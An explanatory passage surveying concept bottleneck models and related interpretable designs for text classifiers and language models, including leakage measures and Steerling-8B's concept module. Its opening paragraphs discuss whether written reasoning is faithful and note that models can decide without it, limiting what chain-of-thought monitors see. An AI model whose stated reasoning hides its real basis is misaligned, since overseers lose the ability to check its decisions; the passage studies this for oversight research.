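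The case for demanding faithfulness is strongest on easy tasks. A model can follow a professor's hint, or call a review negative because it contains "becomes", without needing to work anything out in writing, so the absence of a bad reason from the text is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Monitoring that catches elaborate plans also does little to help a patient or a defendant who wants to know the reason for one decision.

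draganover collects evidence that base models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and asks every leading laboratory to publish how long a task its models can complete that way, as OpenAI has done. For tasks shorter than that, a monitor can't assume the written reasoning was necessary.

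## Can a classifier be made to decide through named concepts?

On an easy task, a model can write out its reasoning and still decide without it. A concept bottleneck model has to decide through its stated reasons. Its concept predictor turns the input into scores for a short list of named concepts, and its label predictor computes the answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern neural networks. The paper's experiments used images, and other researchers later adapted the design to text.

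### Correcting one concept

Suppose a model scores restaurant reviews on food, service and price, where 1 is praise, −1 is criticism and 0 means the review doesn't say. Its label predictor computes

s = 1.0 × food + 0.5 × service + 2.0 × price

and gives "positive" a probability of σ(s). The review reads, "The soup was decent and the waiter was friendly. And what a bargain, at only $90 a head!"

| | Food | Service | Price | s | Probability of "positive" |
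|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| After a person corrects the price | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The model scored the sarcasm as if it were literal. A person who notices this can change the price score to −1, and the label becomes negative without retraining. Anyone can work out the effect of the correction by hand, which isn't possible with an attribution.

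To train such a model, developers need the right concept scores for each training text as well as its label. The usual objective is

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

where the concept loss measures how far the predicted scores are from the annotated ones. For this review, the task loss is about 3.5, but the model could reduce it by lowering the food score instead. The concept loss, a squared error of 4 that comes entirely from the price, shows which score is wrong.

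The bottleneck makes only the step from concepts to label readable. The concept predictor is an ordinary network, so it could still rely on a shortcut when it scores the price.

### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** the concept predictor learns from the annotated concepts, and the label predictor learns from the annotated values, although it will receive predicted values in use.
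- **Sequential:** the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn at once by minimising the total loss.

They tested these methods on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The X-ray figures are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3:

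| Training | Error on X-rays | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary model | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the severity grade. When the researchers replaced two predicted concepts with radiologists' readings, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the lowest error when all ten concepts were corrected, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. But in a joint model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error.

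Concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary model misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with one of them.

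### Letting a language model name the concepts

Radiologists already had a list of concepts, but most text tasks don't come with one. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) applied the design to text with concepts such as "Food", which could be positive, negative or unknown. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, removed the human annotation altogether. Their text bottleneck model repeats four steps up to 30 times:

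1. Find training texts that have similar concept scores but that the model labels badly.
2. Ask GPT-4 for a new concept that separates them, with a question, the possible answers and a score for each.
3. Have GPT-4 answer the question for every text and quote the words that support its answer.
4. Refit a weighted sum of the scores, and keep the concept if predictions improve.

For example, a three-star review praises the food and atmosphere but complains of a limited menu, and a five-star review praises all three. If the only concepts are "Food Quality" and "Atmosphere", both reviews score 1 on each concept. Adding "Menu Variety" as a third concept gives the reviews different scores.

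Ludan and colleagues used about 250 training and 250 test texts for most tasks. These are average accuracies:

| Model | Three sentiment tasks | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4 with up to ten examples | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Text bottleneck model | 89.6% | 74.5% |

BERT would probably do better with more training data. The bottleneck fell furthest behind GPT-3.5 on detecting fake news, where it scored 75.5% against 95.0%. A weighted sum suits sentiment, because praise for the food counts about the same whatever the reviewer thinks of the service. But whether a news claim is true may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum of separate scores can't capture that.

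GPT-4's scores for restaurant concepts agreed well with people's (a median correlation of 0.81), but its scores for fake-news concepts did not (0.32). For a concept called "Fact Checking", GPT-4 generated claims that texts could be fact-checked, although it had no outside sources.

Three of the researchers also judged that 15% of the concepts in six datasets amounted to asking for the label directly. "Customer Recommendation", an important concept for restaurant ratings, seems close to this, since a reviewer who recommends a restaurant has almost stated the rating. GPT-4 sees the whole review each time it scores a concept, so a warm tone could raise the score for price.

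A developer can still spot a shortcut from a concept's name. On SNLI, where many labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone, the model adopted a concept called "Hypothesis Truthfulness".

### A concept layer inside the classifier

GPT-4 has to answer one question per concept for every text, which is too expensive for large datasets. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, calculated that labelling 560,000 texts with 476 concepts would take about 267 million requests. Their method, CB-LLM, trains a classifier to produce the scores itself:

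1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each label, such as "Overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A program sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different label from the text's.
4. A pretrained model such as RoBERTa, with an added concept layer, learns to reproduce these scores.
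5. A final layer learns to predict the label from a weighted sum of the concept scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

The resulting classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary one:

| Model | SST-2 | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| CB-LLM without step 3 | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |

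Step 3, which Sun and colleagues describe as correcting inaccurate scores, closes most of the gap. It uses each review's correct label to make the corrections, so a negative review that praises the lobster gets a target of zero for "Amazing flavors". The concept layer therefore learns partly whether a review is positive, as well as what the reviewer thought of the flavours, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the scores match their names any better.

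The concepts' names are at least partly accurate. When the researchers removed "Overpriced" from the Yelp model, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of them complained about prices. In one of these, praise for the flavours and portions became the main reason for the classification, so "Amazing flavors" was active even when the review was classified as negative. For the other 21%, the "Overpriced" score may also have responded to something else, or the checking model may have made mistakes.

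Crowd workers rated how well each concept's name fitted the texts that scored highest for it. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5, and a bottleneck trained on Llama 3 8B's concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset averaged 2.75. The workers also preferred CB-LLM's explanations in half of the direct comparisons. This preference test measures plausibility, because the workers judged only whether the reasons looked good, although Sun and colleagues call both tests measures of faithfulness.

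### Writing text with a side channel

A few hundred concepts can't determine the next word in a text, so for text generation Sun and colleagues add a side channel, a layer of unnamed values that runs alongside the concept layer. The final layer uses both to predict the next token. But the model could then rely entirely on the side channel and ignore the concepts.

To prevent this, they train a small classifier to guess the concept from the side channel, while the side channel learns to make the guess as uncertain as possible. The side channel's loss is Σ p log p over the classifier's probabilities. With two concepts, it is −0.33 for a guess of 90% to 10% and −0.69 for an even split, so minimising the loss pushes the guess towards an even split. The total loss is the sum of the side channel's loss, the small classifier's loss, the concept loss, the next-token loss and a penalty on the weights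 from the concepts.

The researchers tested the result by setting one concept in a Llama 3 8B model to a high value and checking whether the text it wrote matched. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when another language model finds the text easier to predict:

| | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching texts, without the small classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
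| Matching texts, with it | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Perplexity, full CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |

The extra training clearly makes the concepts matter more. Sun and colleagues regard the perplexity differences as unimportant because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500, but perplexity for Yelp doubled.

These models had only two to 14 concepts, which were the datasets' labels. The "sport" concept can explain why a text is about sport, but the side channel still has to supply most of what determines each word. The small classifier is also linear, so the side channel could keep concept information in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Gao and colleagues say that using a side channel gives up part of the guarantee in return for capability. Other researchers supply many more concepts during a language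 model's pretraining.

### When a score carries more than its name

Even without a side channel, a concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't mention. This is concept leakage. Suppose a firm trains a model on its past decisions about whom to interview. One concept, "sports", should be 1 if the application mentions playing a sport and 0 otherwise. Consider a man the firm invited and a woman it rejected, neither of whom mentions a sport. If the model gives both a score of 0, it can't tell them apart. If it scores the man 0.2 and the woman 0.1, the label predictor can compute σ(40 × (sports − 0.15)), which gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With λ = 1, the average losses are:

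| "Sports" scores | Concept loss | Task loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 for the man, 0.1 for the woman | 0.025 | 0.127 | 0.152 |

Joint training favours the leak because the task loss also adjusts the concept scores. Both leaked scores round to "no sport", so measuring concept accuracy wouldn't reveal the leak. Someone reading the model would conclude that its predictions depend heavily on sport, when it is using the sport score to separate men from women. Correcting the man's score to 0 would lower his probability to 0.002, although he still hasn't mentioned a sport. A larger λ doesn't reliably prevent the leak, because scores of 0.02 and 0.01 with a weight of 400 give the same task loss and almost no concept loss.

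Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* how much information can leak when a concept is missing. Their task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true yes-or-no values of these concepts scored 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

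Separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives on images that contained neither, then trained a label predictor to use the network's scores to tell odd digits from even ones. The true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The score for "four" reflects how much a digit resembles a four, which helps identify other digits.

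### Reducing and testing leakage

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the leak in the hiring example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also attributes leakage to unrounded scores. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an input, so rounding protects less when a model has hundreds of concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduced leakage by training one concept predictor with several label predictors. A code that suits one label predictor may be less useful to the others. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the information in the concept scores. In its image experiments, accuracy rose steadily as people's annotations replaced more of the predicted concepts.

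Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise leakage directly. For each concept, they measure

leakage = max(0, (I(predicted score; label) − I(true score; label)) / H(label))

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, as before. For the two job applicants, the true score says nothing about the label and the predicted score determines it, so the leakage is 1. Their model, f-CBM, adds a squared version of this quantity to the loss. It also replaces the final weighted sum with a learned curve for each concept, because a label predictor that is too simple gives the concept scores a reason to carry extra information.

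They compared several methods on AG News, a text-only dataset with four news topics. One rival was CT-CBM, from Bhan, Choho and colleagues, in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, which uses a small language model to build the concept set without human labels:

| Model | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90.6% | – |
| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.028 |
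| Joint training similar to CB-LLM | 91.0% | 0.212 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.244 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.005 |

The two most accurate bottlenecks leaked the most, so some of their accuracy may come from information that the concept names don't mention. f-CBM's low leakage score is less surprising, because training minimised almost the same quantity. The measure is also computed one concept at a time, so it could miss information spread over several. It compares predictions with "true" scores that a program assigned. If those scores already contain the label, as they do after step 3 of CB-LLM, a model can reproduce them exactly and have no measured leakage.

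Correcting the concepts is a more independent test. If the label predictor uses the scores as their names suggest, replacing them with the true values should make its predictions more accurate. Moreau and colleagues tried this on news articles with pictures. f-CBM's accuracy kept rising as they corrected more concepts. With independent training, accuracy rose at first and then fell slightly. The method similar to CB-LLM hardly changed, and CT-CBM got worse. Here too, the "true" values came from a program, so the test doesn't show that a journalist's corrections would help.

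### Explanations without a fixed list

An incomplete list of concepts encourages leakage, but a complete one is hard to write for text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that useful concepts often depend on the task and the context. Two earlier methods take their concepts from the texts themselves instead of from a prewritten list.

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) treats every phrase in a sentence's grammatical structure as a concept. One added layer removes each phrase's part from the model's internal representation and uses the change in the predicted label's probability to estimate how much the phrase contributed. Another finds the phrases in the training data most similar to the input. For a review that mentions "the good soup", it might return "great food" and "excellent taste". Both layers also learn to predict the label, and training adds each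 layer's loss to the task loss with a weight of 0.1.

Accuracy mostly rose slightly, for example from 94.8% to 95.1% for RoBERTa on SST-2. Rajagopal and colleagues also report that people found the explanations more adequate, trustworthy and understandable than those of widely used alternatives. To test whether the explanations contained enough information to classify the text, they trained a new classifier on the explanations alone. Its accuracy was 84% when the explanations were phrases from the input, compared with 81% for the words that had the most attention and 90% for the full text.

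The phrases retrieved from the training data did even better than the full text. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that they help clarify the input. But the model retrieves them using a representation trained to predict the label, so "great food" may simply reveal a decision it has already made. SelfExplain calls these phrases influential, but it selects them by similarity and doesn't test their influence.

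*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) introduces HINT, a classifier that explains its labels for long documents by topic. It learns only from documents and their labels. One part of the network represents what each sentence implies about the label, and another groups words into topics without using the label. The model then combines the sentences, giving more weight to links between those with similar topics. In one negative film review, it marks as negative a sentence about the actors' performance and another about the inconsistent plot, and it shows how much each topic matters to the whole review.

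HINT was about as accurate as leading classifiers on three datasets of reviews and news. Yan and colleagues report that its explanations were more faithful to its predictions than word-level explanations, and that people understood them better. The improvement in understanding is plausible for a long review, where a list of words like "awful" and "great" doesn't show what the writer disliked.

Neither method has a bottleneck, though. SelfExplain predicts from a representation of the full text, and its explanation layers affect that prediction only through training. HINT's topics determine how sentences are combined, but the sentence representations are not named concepts. Changing "plot" from negative to positive in HINT's explanation would therefore not change the label, whereas correcting the price changed the label of the restaurant review.

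## Can a language model be pretrained to think in named concepts?

Sun and colleagues added at most 14 named concepts to an already pretrained language model. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, around more than 33,000 named concepts from the first step of pretraining. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs promised that users can trace any generated token to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to the model's training data. Madsen and colleagues later described how they built the model, what they measured and what went wrong.

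Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next token, so it is also trained to handle missing words. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. The task loss is the usual one, computed only over the hidden positions.

### Finding 33,000 concepts

No existing list of concepts was broad enough to describe web pages, research papers and computer code, so Madsen and colleagues extracted one from the texts themselves:

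1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, of about 150 tokens for ordinary prose and 256 for mathematics and code.
2. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. A passage about rare creatures in a Pokémon game got tags such as "video-games", "random-generation" and "how-to". There were 14 million different tags in all.
3. A program grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that Mistral rated as incoherent.
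4. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, and the team merged near-duplicates.
5. A smaller network learned to assign the finished concepts to new text. It then labelled 11 billion chunks, which contain about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all describe content, and about 130 cover tone, references to demographic groups and categories relevant to alignment.

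The labels became less accurate at each step. Mistral rated how clearly each tag or concept was present in its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a passing connection and 3 means "moderately present". The average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts made from them, and 2.94 for the concepts the smaller network assigned to new text, so many of the labels Steerling learned from were marginal to the text. Mistral was judging tags and names it had written itself, but people who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 higher.

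A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so the team also ran a human study. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that occur unusually often in chunks with that label. In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these words, wrote a name for them and rated how coherent they were. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

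| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another annotator, in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 |

People clearly preferred Mistral's names to the wrong ones. Its lead over the human names is harder to interpret, because Mistral wrote its names from the cluster's tags, while the annotators had only the word list. The study also tests only the labelled texts, not Steerling, so it can show that "Mediterranean cuisine" is a good name for a group of chunks, but not that the variable with that name inside Steerling responds to Mediterranean cuisine.

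### An exact sum

The last transformer layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each position, called the hidden state h. In Steerling it has 4,096 numbers. The final step multiplies h by a list of weights W for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is that token's output score. Steerling's concept module sits between these two steps and rewrites h as a sum:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

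For each concept, the module computes an activation between 0 and 1 from h and multiplies it by the concept's direction, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The result is that concept's part of the sum. Besides the 33,732 named concepts, there are 101,196 unnamed ones, whose meanings nobody sets in advance. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting every concept's part.

As an invented example, suppose h has only two numbers, (1.4, 0.8), and the weights for the token "delicious" are (2, 1). The token's output score is then 1.4 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.6.

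| Part | Activation | Direction | Part of h | Contribution to "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Praise for food" | 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| "Complaints about price" | 0.2 | (−1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | (1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Total | | | (1.4, 0.8) | 3.6 |

The contributions add up exactly, whereas a tool like LIME can only estimate them. The sum is exact because the residual is defined as the difference between h and the concepts, so the total is correct whatever the activations and directions are. Renaming "Praise for food" to "Astronomy" wouldn't change any number in the table. Madsen and colleagues accept this, and treat the accuracy of the names as a separate condition that concept leakage can break even when the contributions add up.

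Steerling's module computes its activations only after all 32 transformer layers have run. The named concepts therefore describe the state those layers arrive at, not the steps that led there. It would be more accurate to say that Steerling summarises its computation in named concepts than that it thinks in them.

It isn't a strict bottleneck either. With the residual included, the final step receives all of h, as in an ordinary model. Only the training pushes the model to put information into the named concepts.

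### Four losses

Steerling's total loss adds three interpretability losses to the task loss, all with a weight of 1.

The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the training program counts a chunk as containing the concept if any token shows it:

chunk score = 1 − product of (1 − activation) over the tokens

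If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the chunk score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.712. The loss is then −ln 0.712 = 0.34 if the chunk has the label and −ln 0.288 = 1.24 if it doesn't. The rule copes with imprecise labels, but it doesn't force the model to locate the concept, because a hundred tokens with an activation of 0.03 each would give a chunk score of 0.95. The loss also treats a missing label as proof that the concept is absent, although the labelling network may have missed it.

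The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply what the named ones leave out. Suppose that in the restaurant example, praise for food is labeled present and complaints about price are labeled absent. The true named part is then (1, 0), which leaves (0.4, 0.8) for the unnamed concepts. They currently supply (0.5, 0.2), so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37.

The independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating information in the named ones. It measures how much the two parts of the sum rise and fall together across many tokens, and it is zero when they have no linear relationship. A linear measure suits an output score that is a sum, but like the linear classifier of Sun and colleagues, it can miss information the two parts share in nonlinear ways. This loss and the reconstruction loss adjust only the unnamed concepts.

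The concept activations are nearly random early in training, and later the task loss can cause concept leakage. To limit both problems, the program starts by building the named part from the true labels instead of the model's predictions. The share of cases in which it does this falls gradually from 100% to 50% during pretraining, and reaches zero in a later stage of training. The unnamed part has no true labels, so the program substitutes what the named part's true labels leave unaccounted for, and phases this out in a similar way.

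In a test with a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues used a schedule in which the share of true labels fell to zero during pretraining. Language performance stayed the same, but the words each concept promoted fitted its name much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.7. This suggests that a concept's meaning drifts when training relies too heavily on the task loss.

### What the readability scores count

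Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 0.876 of Steerling's predictions. This figure, called concept contribution, is the combined share of an output score that comes from named and unnamed concepts, ignoring the signs of the contributions. In the restaurant example, the named concepts contribute 1.6 in total, the unnamed one 1.2 and the residual 0.8, so concept contribution is (1.6 + 1.2) / 3.6 = 0.78. The named concepts alone account for only 0.44. The 0.876 therefore doesn't show how much of a prediction has a readable reason, and a model could score close to 1 with its named concepts contributing almost nothing.

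Removing the residual would raise the score to exactly 1. The team tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its task loss was worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a text continues and guessing gives 0.25, accuracy levelled off at 0.31 instead of 0.36. The team kept the residual but limited its use by randomly dropping some of it during training.

The second headline figure is an alignment score of 3.77 out of 5. For a random sample of concepts, the team listed the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most, and Mistral rated how well they matched the concept's name. A 4 means that most tokens fit, and a 3 means that many are off topic. The result is fairly good evidence that the directions are related to their names, especially since no pretraining loss rewarded this match. But the score covers only the tokens a concept promotes, so it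 doesn't show whether the concept activates on the right text. For example, "Complaints about price" could promote "overpriced" and "expensive" but activate whenever a review sounds annoyed.

The concept loss on new text was 0.002, which is little evidence that the model predicts concepts well. The labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk in the team's test sample. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also score about 0.002.

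### Does the cost grow with scale?

To find out what the concept module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models of four kinds. Some predicted the next token in the usual way (autoregressive models) and others used diffusion, and each kind came with and without concepts. For several computing budgets they found the best model size, and then fitted curves to show how the loss falls as the budget grows:

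| Model | Fall in loss for ten times the compute | Estimated lowest possible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts add a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. In their table, models with concepts improve faster and end up better, but the researchers don't take this literally. The list of concepts is equally long for every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and 4% in Steerling. This handicaps small models more than large ones, which makes the curves for models with concepts look steeper.

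The data are compatible with that but don't establish it. The paper refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, yet the budgets it lists for the fitted curves run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for models with concepts. The two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. The intervals for the lowest possible loss are also very wide.

Steerling was a harder test of the curves because it used about 250 times the compute of the largest budget in the study. The fit predicted a loss of 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the right token about 10% less probability than expected, on a geometric average. A simpler straight-line fit predicted 2.25. The first fit forecast Steerling's loss fairly well, but it doesn't show how much of that loss is due to its concepts. Measuring that would require a model of the same size trained on the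 same data without them.

The readability scores also improved with scale in both kinds of model. The team fitted two formulas to them, one that uses only total compute and one that treats model size and amount of data separately. Here is what each predicted for Steerling:

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
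| Alignment of names (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Madsen and colleagues say that the independence loss was lower than predicted. That is true for the first formula, but the loss was two and a half times what the second formula predicted, and the second fits the smaller models better. The direction of the trends is more believable than any particular extrapolation.

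### What went wrong in the first run

Steerling's pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and ran for about three weeks on 320 graphics processors. Halfway through, its scores started to fall on the MMLU exam questions and on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. By the end, its MMLU score had fallen by about a quarter from its peak, to 29.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

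Hiding tokens probably caused the decline. The program hid about 20% of them at the start and gradually raised this to about 80%, a schedule that had done slightly better in small tests. The decline began roughly when the share passed one half, after which the model had little text to work from. In a later experiment, heavy hiding lowered the MMLU score further, to 28.0%, while an even spread of light and heavy hiding raised it to 41.6%.

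In the last third of the run, the independence loss also rose sharply, so the named and unnamed concepts were carrying overlapping information. An attribution to a named concept is less informative when an unnamed concept carries the same information. Madsen and colleagues blame the heavy hiding together with the declining use of true labels. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it separately, and nothing similar had appeared in the smaller models.

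Steering was unreliable as well. To steer the model towards a concept, the program adds the concept's direction to the hidden state in several successive layers while the model writes. Mistral scored the results from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for the quality of the text, with the harmonic mean as a combined score:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
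| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the repairs | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt but damaged the writing. For roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, the concept's own activation stayed near zero however strongly the program steered. Steering adds to the model's hidden state, and training had never included such additions, so the model had not learned to respond to them.

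### What further training repaired

Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens. They went back to an even spread of light and heavy hiding, added far more mathematics and code, and phased out the true labels completely. They dropped the residual more often and limited each prediction to at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. They also extended the independence loss to the residual, because it too could contain information about named concepts.

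To improve steering, the researchers added four short training phases with labels for individual tokens. They injected a concept's direction at the tokens that express it, and two extra losses trained the model to activate that concept and give more probability to its characteristic words. In a comparison on a shorter run, these phases raised the combined steering score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left the other benchmarks almost unchanged.

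The repairs to the model's abilities worked well, raising MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4% and school mathematics from 14.0% to 44.4%. Readability changed less. Concept contribution went from 0.851 to 0.876, alignment from 3.73 to 3.77, and the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55. Steering improved on both scores, but its combined score of 1.15 only matches what putting the concept in the prompt achieved before the repairs.

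The repaired Steerling model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. That is within about 10%, in relative terms, of the 57.8% average for the six open models in the comparison, which were all trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but it was ten points behind LLaDA 8B, which is also a diffusion model, and nearly 16 behind OLMo 2 7B.

Training the model to follow instructions widened the gap. The instruction-following version averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, compared with 45.4% for five comparable models. Its independence loss also went up to 2.86, worse than before the repairs, although training still penalised it. Concept contribution and alignment both rose slightly, so these scores can improve while the named and unnamed concepts become more entangled.

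### A test by outsiders

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing Steerling's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave it 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard needing urgent action. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with correctly detected hazards and set their activations to various values. Surprisingly, switching these concepts off worked best. This corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made Steerling miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

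This is the kind of intervention that named concepts are supposed to make possible, so the failure counts against Steerling. But the test was unfavourable. Basu and colleagues replaced activations in the concept module, whereas Madsen and colleagues steer by adding directions in earlier layers. Steerling could also barely tell hazards from harmless cases, flagging 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it had little medical judgement for an edit to bring out. Much of the change may also have been noise. If Steerling had answered every case again at random, flagging 36% of them, it would have corrected about 36% of the misses and spoiled about 64% of the detections. The results for random concepts were close to this, at 31% and 62%.

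Basu and colleagues blame the failure partly on sparsity, because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But with 33,732 concepts, the remaining 0.08% is about 27, which is a reasonable number for one passage. They also call the list medical, though only 8% of it is medicine. A fairer test would use the recommended way of steering on a task the model can do.

A short forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that rewarding a model for matching concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. This can't happen in Steerling, because each active concept is a term in the output score. A weaker version of the objection still holds, since the layers below could compute an answer from factors that no concept represents, and the module would then divide the result among whichever concepts it had learned to associate with that answer.

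### Concepts in the middle of the network

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, insert concepts earlier, where later layers can compute with them. Their method, CoCoMix, also takes its concepts from a different place. They are the features that a sparse autoencoder learned from the internal states of GPT-2, a small older language model. Nobody chooses these concepts for their meaning. Training the new model then involves four steps at each token:

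1. Multiply each feature's value by the slope of GPT-2's loss, to estimate which features mattered most for predicting the next token.
2. Train the new model to predict those features from its own hidden state, with an extra loss weighted by λ.
3. Compress the predicted features into a single list of numbers.
4. Insert this list after the token's hidden state, as if it were an extra token, and pass both to the remaining layers.

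The main benefit was better prediction. A model with 1.38 billion parameters matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens, although GPT-2 had less than a tenth as many parameters. The reduction in compute is smaller because the extra positions increase the compute needed per token. In shorter runs of 20 billion tokens, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 48.7% to 49.7%. Predicting the concepts and inserting them both contributed to the gain.

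CoCoMix offers much weaker guarantees about reasons than Steerling. The ordinary hidden states continue alongside the inserted concepts, so later layers can bypass the concepts, and no exact sum shows how much each concept contributed. The evidence for control consists of examples, such as the model continuing a sentence about the best platform for buying tickets with "Ticketmaster.com" when Tack and colleagues amplified a concept related to website addresses. They didn't measure how often such edits work, or whether people would recognise most of the concepts.

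## Can training make a model's internal computation readable?

Steerling's named concepts describe the state its layers produce, but the layers themselves are as hard to read as any other model's. Some researchers instead train a network whose computation is simple enough to trace, then examine and name its parts.

### Why ordinary neurons are hard to read

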